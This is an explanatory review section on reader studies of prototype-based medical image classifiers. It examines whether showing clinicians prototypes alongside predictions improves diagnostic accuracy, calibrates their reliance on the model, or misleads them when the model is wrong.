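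Researchers could measure this by mixing decoys into the review, such as random patches from lesions of the right class or matches chosen by an untrained network. If radiologists approved 60% of the decoys, the 20 acceptable matches out of 30 in the mammography study would be unremarkable. If they approved 10%, the same result would be good evidence that the network had learned something close to a clinical idea of similarity. None of the four rating studies used decoys, so their approval rates have no baseline.

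It would also help to ask experts to explain their scores. Unlike a rating of 4, a radiologist's comment that "both margins are ragged" names a property that the developers can test by altering the image.

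## What changes when clinicians decide with prototypes in view

A radiologist may find a prototype convincing and still make the same diagnosis as before, or a worse one. Researchers measure the effect on decisions with reader studies, in which clinicians judge the same cases with and without an aid. The researchers compare the answers with a more reliable record, such as a biopsy result.

### Separating the prototypes from the prediction

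A prototype classifier gives clinicians a prediction and prototypes, and the prediction alone can improve their decisions. If the model is more accurate than they are, they will do better by copying its answer, even if they never look at a prototype. Showing that the prototypes help therefore requires comparing clinicians who see only the prediction with clinicians who also see the prototypes.

Suppose clinicians are right in 60% of cases without help and 76% with predictions and prototypes. If they would have reached 75% with predictions alone, the prototypes added one point. If they would have reached 80%, the prototypes lowered their accuracy by four points. A study without a prediction-only condition would show the same 16-point gain either way.

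Four reader studies with prototypes differ on this point. Barnett and colleagues tested their EEG classifier, and Yan and colleagues tested their breast ultrasound system. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) studied radiologists who judged lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Nicolson and colleagues asked clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus.

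| Study | Clinicians | Cases | What the clinicians saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG (Barnett and colleagues) | 8 | 100 recordings | No aid, or prediction and prototype |
| Breast ultrasound (Yan and colleagues) | 9 | 120 lesions | No aid, then prediction and prototypes, with an additional test of the prediction alone |
| Lung nodules (Gallée and colleagues) | 6 | 36 nodules, 12 per condition | Prediction, or prediction and scores for visual features, or both of these and prototypes |
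| Fetal age (Nicolson and colleagues) | 10 | 65 images | No aid, then prediction, then prediction and prototypes |

### Gains from the whole aid

The largest improvement comes from the EEG study, which has no prediction-only condition. Its eight participants included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several fields, but no EEG experts. They sorted 100 recordings into six patterns, one of them seizures, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Everyone classified the recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the aid and once without. Barnett and colleagues randomized who had the aid first, so practice is unlikely to explain the result.

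Mean accuracy rose from 47% without the aid to 71% with it. All eight participants improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points. The published version of the study, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024), reports the same increase and the same two conditions.

The screen showed the new recording, one prototype, and a bar chart of the probability that the model gave to each pattern. A participant could have ignored the prototype and picked the tallest bar every time. Participants took longer with the aid, 32 seconds per recording instead of 25, so they were probably studying something on the screen, but we can't tell from the times what it was. Any two participants also agreed more often with the aid, on 62% of recordings instead of 47%, as we would expect if they were all looking at the same bar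 chart.

Two comments suggest that the chart mattered more than the prototypes, though each came from only one participant. One wrote, "It is useful to have the probabilities". The other criticized the prototypes, saying that the AI "seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg".

Prototypes might also teach people to recognize the patterns themselves, but the participants' scores give little support for this. All seven who answered a survey felt they had improved at recognizing the patterns after the stage with the aid, while only three felt so after the stage without it. The three people who used the aid first averaged 49% when they worked without it two weeks later, compared with 46% for the five who started without it. The groups were too small to rule out some learning, but most of the benefit evidently disappeared when the aid was removed.

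The 100 recordings were also fairly clear examples, because Barnett and colleagues chose ones on which the expert raters largely agreed. Clinicians may need help most with ambiguous recordings, where the gain could be quite different.

The main comparison in the ultrasound study has the same limitation. Nine radiologists first judged 120 lesions, half of them malignant, from the images alone. They then saw the model's probability of malignancy and six prototypes with their contribution scores, and could change their answers. The table gives the average percentage of lesions they classified correctly, calculated from the individual results.

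| Radiologists | Without the aid | With the aid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three juniors (one or two years' experience) | 65.5 | 73.0 | +7.5 |
| Three with three to five years' experience | 74.7 | 79.7 | +5.0 |
| Three seniors (at least ten years' experience) | 80.8 | 83.3 | +2.5 |

Juniors gained the most on average, but one radiologist accounts for the seniors' entire gain. That radiologist started at 73.3% accuracy and improved by 7.5 points, while the other two seniors started at about 85% and didn't change. The benefit may therefore depend on a radiologist's starting accuracy, and only indirectly on years of experience.

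The effect on biopsies is easier to interpret. With the aid, the two least experienced radiologists recommended biopsies for four and eight more of the 60 cancers, and a third recommended two more. Five recommended the same number, though three of them had already recommended a biopsy for every cancer, and the most experienced radiologist recommended one fewer. Yan and colleagues write that eight of the nine suggested more biopsies for malignant lesions, but their own table shows an increase for only three. Six radiologists recommended fewer biopsies for benign lesions, one of them ten fewer.

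The radiologists seem to have done more than copy the model. Yan and colleagues plotted the model's trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms as a curve, and compared it with the nine radiologists' results under four ways of scoring. Most of these 36 results were below the curve before the radiologists had the aid, and 26 were above it afterwards. At those 26 points, a radiologist with the aid did better than the model could have done alone. But the radiologists always used the aid on their second look at a lesion, so some of them might have corrected mistakes without it.

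### Prototypes added to a prediction

Nicolson and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of what prototypes add. Their participants were nine sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, and an obstetric registrar, a doctor training in the care of pregnant women. Sonographers normally estimate a fetus's age by measuring structures such as the head and comparing the measurements with a growth chart. In this study, the participants had to estimate the age by eye from an image of the head. None had training in this task, and according to the researchers nobody is an expert at it.

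The participants judged 65 images in three stages, at least 24 hours apart. They worked without help in the first stage. In the second they saw the model's prediction, given as a range of about two weeks, and in the third they also saw the prototypes and heat maps.

| Average result | No aid | Prediction | Prediction and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
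| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The predictions reduced the average error by 7.8 days, a large and statistically significant improvement. The prototypes reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). Comparing only the first and last stages would have shown an improvement of 9.2 days, and a reader could easily have credited all of it to the prototypes.

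This doesn't prove that the prototypes were useless. The same clinicians took part in both stages, but the researchers' test treats them as different people, which makes a small difference harder to detect. Comparing each clinician's results between stages, using the ten individual changes in the published results, gives a p-value of about 0.35. The 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a deterioration of about 1.7 days. The study is too small to distinguish a useful benefit from no benefit or a little harm.

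The order of the stages adds to the uncertainty. Nicolson and colleagues showed everyone the prototypes last, after participants had already judged the same images twice. Practice could have produced some of the 1.4-day improvement. Participants may also have been bored by then, which would have hidden some of the benefit. Barnett and colleagues varied the order but, unlike Nicolson and colleagues, had no prediction-only condition.

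The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days. The clinicians would therefore have done better by adopting every prediction than they did by combining the predictions with their own judgment, whether or not they saw prototypes. Their lack of training in the task probably explains much of this. The radiologists in the ultrasound study, who were judging the kind of image they work with, had more to contribute.

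Yan and colleagues also ran a test in which radiologists saw only the probability of malignancy. They report that radiologists made better assessments with the prototypes and contribution scores than with the probability alone. This is the right comparison, but the main article doesn't give the size of the difference or the order in which the radiologists took the two tests, so the result is weak evidence by itself. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the prototypes from that of the contribution scores. A radiologist might benefit from learning that the grayscale image contributed more than the Doppler image without studying any of the prototypes.

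One example from Yan and colleagues shows how hard it is to attribute a particular decision to the prototypes. The model gave a malignant lesion a 55% probability of malignancy, close to even odds. Three of the nine radiologists nevertheless moved towards a diagnosis of cancer. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the display, in which a malignant grayscale prototype had the highest contribution score. That is plausible, but the radiologists may also have changed their minds because they looked at the case again or saw the model's probability.

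### Following advice and following it wisely

Clinicians' average error can fall because they follow a good model more often, even if they can't tell its good predictions from its bad ones. Nicolson and colleagues therefore measured separately how much the clinicians followed the model and whether they were right to do so.

Weight of advice is the standard measure of how far someone moves towards an adviser's answer. If a clinician's estimate is $a$ before seeing the advice and $b$ afterwards, and the model's estimate is $m$, then

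$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{a-b}{a-m}.$$

Suppose a clinician first estimates 150 days, the model estimates 170, and the clinician then revises the estimate to 163. The clinician has moved 13 of the 20 days towards the model, so the weight of advice is 0.65. A value of 0 means the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means the clinician adopted it fully. The value is negative if the clinician moves away from the model's estimate and greater than 1 if the clinician overshoots it. Nicolson and colleagues left out cases in which the first estimate was already within a week of the model's, because the two already agreed.

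The clinicians' average weight of advice was 0.65 with predictions alone and 0.71 with prototypes, but the difference was not significant. They gave the model's answer more weight than their own in both stages.

A high weight of advice is desirable only when the model's advice is good. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is better than one's own judgment and ignoring it when it is worse. Nicolson and colleagues count a clinician as relying on the model if the revised estimate is closer to the model's than the first estimate was. They then check whether the model or the clinician's first estimate was closer to the truth. The table continues the example, with a first estimate of 150 days and a prediction of 170.

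| True age in days | Closer to the truth at first | Clinician's new estimate | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 | Model (2 days off, clinician 18) | 163 | Appropriate reliance |
| 168 | Model | 150 | Under-reliance |
| 155 | Clinician (5 days off, model 15) | 163 | Over-reliance |
| 155 | Clinician | 150 | Appropriate reliance |

The clinician who moves to 163 days has the same weight of advice whatever the true age, but whether the move is wise depends on the true age. An advantage of this definition is that nobody has to decide how many days off a prediction must be to count as wrong.

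The definition can give odd results, though. If the true age is 159 days, the clinician's first estimate is 9 days off and the model's is 11 days off. A clinician who then moves to 159 gets the right answer, but the definition counts this as over-reliance because the model's estimate was slightly worse than the clinician's first one. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether the reliance was justified, not whether the estimate improved.

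Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of estimates with predictions alone and 69.2% with prototypes (p = 0.3). Even a clear increase would have been hard to interpret, because a clinician who blindly followed a very accurate model would also score well. If the model were closer to the truth than the clinician in 80% of cases, blind following would score 80%. To show that prototypes help clinicians recognize bad advice, researchers would have to look separately at the cases where the model was worse.

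With prototypes in view, these clinicians under-relied on advice about twice as often as they over-relied on it, so their mistake was usually to ignore advice that was better than their own judgment. Developers often worry about over-reliance, and the lung study provides some support for that concern.

### When the prediction is wrong

In the lung study, half of the model's predictions were deliberately wrong. Six radiologists, four of them with more than nine years' experience, judged 36 nodules on a five-point scale from benign to malignant. For 12 nodules, they saw only the model's prediction. For another 12, they also saw the model's scores for visual features such as roundness, texture and margin sharpness. For the last 12, they saw the prediction, the scores and a prototype for each feature.

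The Proto-Caps model partly solves the problem of unnamed prototypes. Its developers trained it on radiologists' ratings of features such as the margin, and each prototype illustrates one of these features. A radiologist who sees a prototype for the margin therefore knows that the comparison is supposed to be about the margin.

When the prediction was right, radiologists were most accurate with both scores and prototypes, but when it was wrong, they were least accurate with both, and scores alone made little difference. Gallée and colleagues show these results only as box plots, without percentages or a significance test, so the size of the effects is uncertain. Each radiologist saw only six wrong predictions per condition, so one different answer would change that person's accuracy on those cases by 17 percentage points.

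The radiologists also saw different nodules in each condition. If the 12 nodules with prototypes included some especially misleading ones, accuracy could have fallen for that reason alone. A later paper, *Proto-Caps* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2025), describes the study as if every nodule had appeared in all three conditions. That would have been a stronger design, but the original paper describes three separate sets.

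The confidence ratings fit the same interpretation. Radiologists were fairly confident in correct predictions whether or not they saw an explanation. For wrong predictions, their confidence tended to rise as the model gave more explanation. Gallée and colleagues connect this with psychological research in which people became more confident in a hypothesis after receiving an explanation for it.

These results are a reason to worry about prototypes when the model is wrong, but they don't show that prototypes would do more harm than good overall. Proto-Caps is right about 93% of the time on its usual test images. Suppose prototypes raise radiologists' accuracy by 5 points when the model is right and lower it by 20 points when it is wrong. In a study with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, accuracy would fall by 7.5 points on average. With a model that is right 93% of the time, it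 would rise by about 3 points. The overall effect depends on the size of both changes and on the model's accuracy in a particular hospital, and nobody has measured these together for Proto-Caps.

The radiologists also had less information than usual. They normally examine a nodule in three dimensions, adjust the contrast, and know the patient's history. Here they had a single flat image with fixed contrast and no history. Gallée and colleagues suspect that this made the radiologists less sure of themselves and more willing to accept a prediction that came with reasons.

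The developers, Gallée and colleagues, had hoped for the opposite effect. They argue that users can recognize a wrong diagnosis when the prototypes don't resemble the new nodule. As evidence that the explanations reflect the model's decision, they report that knowing whether its feature scores are right lets one tell with 94.1% accuracy whether its malignancy prediction is right. But the malignancy prediction is right about 93% of the time anyway, so always guessing "right" would be almost as accurate. A radiologist would also have to work out which feature scores were wrong, because the display doesn't show this.

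Gallée and colleagues now call the explanations "persuasive" and suggest using them mainly while a model is being developed and tested. In the clinic, they would have the system intervene only when it suspects a radiologist has missed a cancer. That would limit how often a wrong explanation could mislead someone, although the remaining warnings could still be persuasive and wrong.

Yan and colleagues are more optimistic about wrong predictions. For each lesion, they asked the ultrasound radiologists whether they accepted the predicted risk, whether the prototypes resembled the lesion, and whether the contribution scores made sense. When the model was wrong, most radiologists rejected the risk and the contribution scores but still thought the prototypes resembled the lesion. Yan and colleagues conclude that the explanations can help radiologists keep to their original decision.

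The radiologists had formed an opinion of each lesion before they saw the prediction, and may have rejected the prediction simply because it differed. This explanation fits their answers at least as well. If they see a resemblance both when the model is right and when it is wrong, the resemblance doesn't help them detect errors. The contribution scores, which are numbers rather than prototypes, could have helped them.

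Research on other kinds of explanation also gives reason for caution. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians about explanations in text, in pictures and in both. Half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses across the methods tested. The physicians preferred a box around the relevant area together with a written report. The survey offers no direct evidence about prototypes.

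Some developers of prototype systems share this concern. *GRAPE* (2026) describes a prototype-based system for chest X-rays that clinicians can correct. It warns that a plausible explanation may not reflect how the model decided, and that clinicians who rely too much on similarity maps may anchor their diagnosis to a misleading picture. These warnings aren't based on a reader study.

### Differences between clinicians

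The average error in the fetal age study obscures large differences between clinicians. Six of the ten made smaller errors with prototypes than with predictions alone, and four made larger ones. The changes ranged from an improvement of 7.1 days to a deterioration of 4.6 days.

One clinician's estimates agreed with the model's range 49% of the time with predictions alone and 98% of the time with prototypes. This clinician's error fell by 7.1 days, and they commented that seeing the relevant area of the image had improved "trust and understanding". Since the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, anything that persuaded a clinician to follow it would probably have reduced their error, whether or not the explanation was faithful.

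Another clinician's agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. The clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and stopped revealing the predictions. The prototypes did harm here by discouraging the clinician from following good advice, whereas the opposite apparently happened in the lung study.

Following the model doesn't explain every change. One clinician improved by 7.1 days but agreed with the model in only about a third of cases, even with prototypes. The clinician used the display to decide where to look, although it was "completely off" at times. The prototypes may have directed attention to a useful part of the head before the clinician made an independent estimate. Similarly, a radiologist told Gallée and colleagues that the examples could draw attention back to overlooked parts of the nodule.

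Others found the comparisons baffling. One wrote that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". The box sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the forehead bone, while the new image showed the head in a different position. The same person said that nobody can analyze some of the marked areas with the naked eye, "but maybe the algorithm can". One of the radiologists who rated the tomosynthesis model had suggested something similar.

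A clinician whose result hardly changed saw no need for the prototypes. This person wrote that if the algorithm "has been proven to be accurate", that is enough explanation to use it confidently. Ghassemi and colleagues take much the same position when they recommend validation over explanation. The position is sensible in this case because the clinician's estimates always fell within the model's range, with and without prototypes.

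Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve (agreement with this statement correlated with change in error at −0.74). They seem to have judged fairly well whether the explanations were useful to them, unlike the lay participants in *HIVE*, who often overestimated their understanding. But with only ten clinicians, a few individuals could have produced much of this correlation.

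The clinicians' age, experience and opinions about AI didn't predict who would benefit from prototypes, and neither did anything else the researchers knew about them beforehand. A hospital therefore couldn't use these characteristics to decide who should see prototypes. Letting clinicians try the display and turn it off might work better, but the researchers didn't test this.

Nicolson and colleagues prefer to look for a format that works for most clinicians rather than tailor explanations to individuals. None of the participants had analyzed images with heat maps before, and they were used to measurements and anatomical landmarks. The comparisons may have taken so much effort to interpret that participants had little attention left for the fetus's age. More training, or prototypes linked to diagnostic guidelines, might reduce the differences. The lung study suggests that this wouldn't be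 enough to prevent errors, since its prototypes illustrated features that radiologists routinely use.

### Confidence and trust

Prototypes had no significant effect on how much the clinicians said they trusted the model. Nicolson and colleagues had hypothesized that trust would increase, as researchers often expect when a model's output is explained. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" went from 2.5 to 3.1, so if anything, the clinicians trusted the model less after seeing how it made its comparisons. Nicolson and colleagues define trust as an attitude and reliance as behavior, because a person can follow a model without trusting it much.

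This model was far more accurate than the clinicians, so trusting it less was likely to make their estimates worse. Less trust would have been a good result if the prototypes had exposed a bad model. By the end of the study, the clinicians were also less comfortable with the idea of using machine learning for this task in their own practice, and their average rating fell from 4.3 to 3.5. The researchers asked about this only before the first stage and after the last, so the prototypes may not have caused the decline.

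The clinicians still became slightly more confident in their own estimates at each stage. With prototypes, those who found the explanations helpful rated their confidence 2 or 4 more often and 3 less often. Nicolson and colleagues think that these clinicians used the prototypes to judge which estimates were reliable. That would be valuable even without a lower average error, because a sonographer could take measurements whenever an estimate seemed doubtful. To confirm this, researchers would have to show that estimates rated 4 were closer to the truth than those rated 2.

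All nine radiologists in the ultrasound study said the aid was effective, by which they could have meant that it made them more confident, improved their decisions, or both. Two of the senior radiologists were no more accurate with the aid at telling benign from malignant lesions. Any benefit they got from it on that task was greater confidence, which could lead them to defend their mistakes as firmly as their correct diagnoses.

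The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems can correctly interpret the output, for example using interpretation tools. Nicolson and colleagues point out that explanations may make some users' decisions worse, and suggest that regulators evaluate clinicians and models together. Regulators who only checked whether an explanation exists would miss the clinicians whose errors grew when they saw one.

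### A stronger test of prototypes

A better study would combine the strengths of these four. Each clinician would work without help, with predictions alone, and with both predictions and prototypes, in an order that varies between clinicians. Across the group, the same cases would appear in every condition so that difficult cases couldn't distort the comparison. The larger set of cases would match the model's normal error rate, and a separate set would contain enough wrong predictions to show whether prototypes help clinicians notice them.

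A comparison would also need about 75 clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, if prototypes really reduce the error in estimates of fetal age by 1.4 days and other clinicians vary as much as the ten in this study. Recruiting that many specialists is expensive, which helps explain why the existing studies are so small.

Even a prediction-only condition can't show whether the content of the prototypes matters, because any picture of a similar lesion might make clinicians look more carefully or feel more confident. Researchers could test this by showing some clinicians images from the predicted class that the model didn't use in its calculation. If clinicians did equally well with these images, the benefit would come from seeing examples, and a hospital could get it from an ordinary black-box model and a library of past cases.

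Longer studies might give different results, because Nicolson and colleagues recorded only the clinicians' first reactions to an unfamiliar display. Over several months, sonographers might learn which matches to distrust, or they might stop looking at the prototypes.
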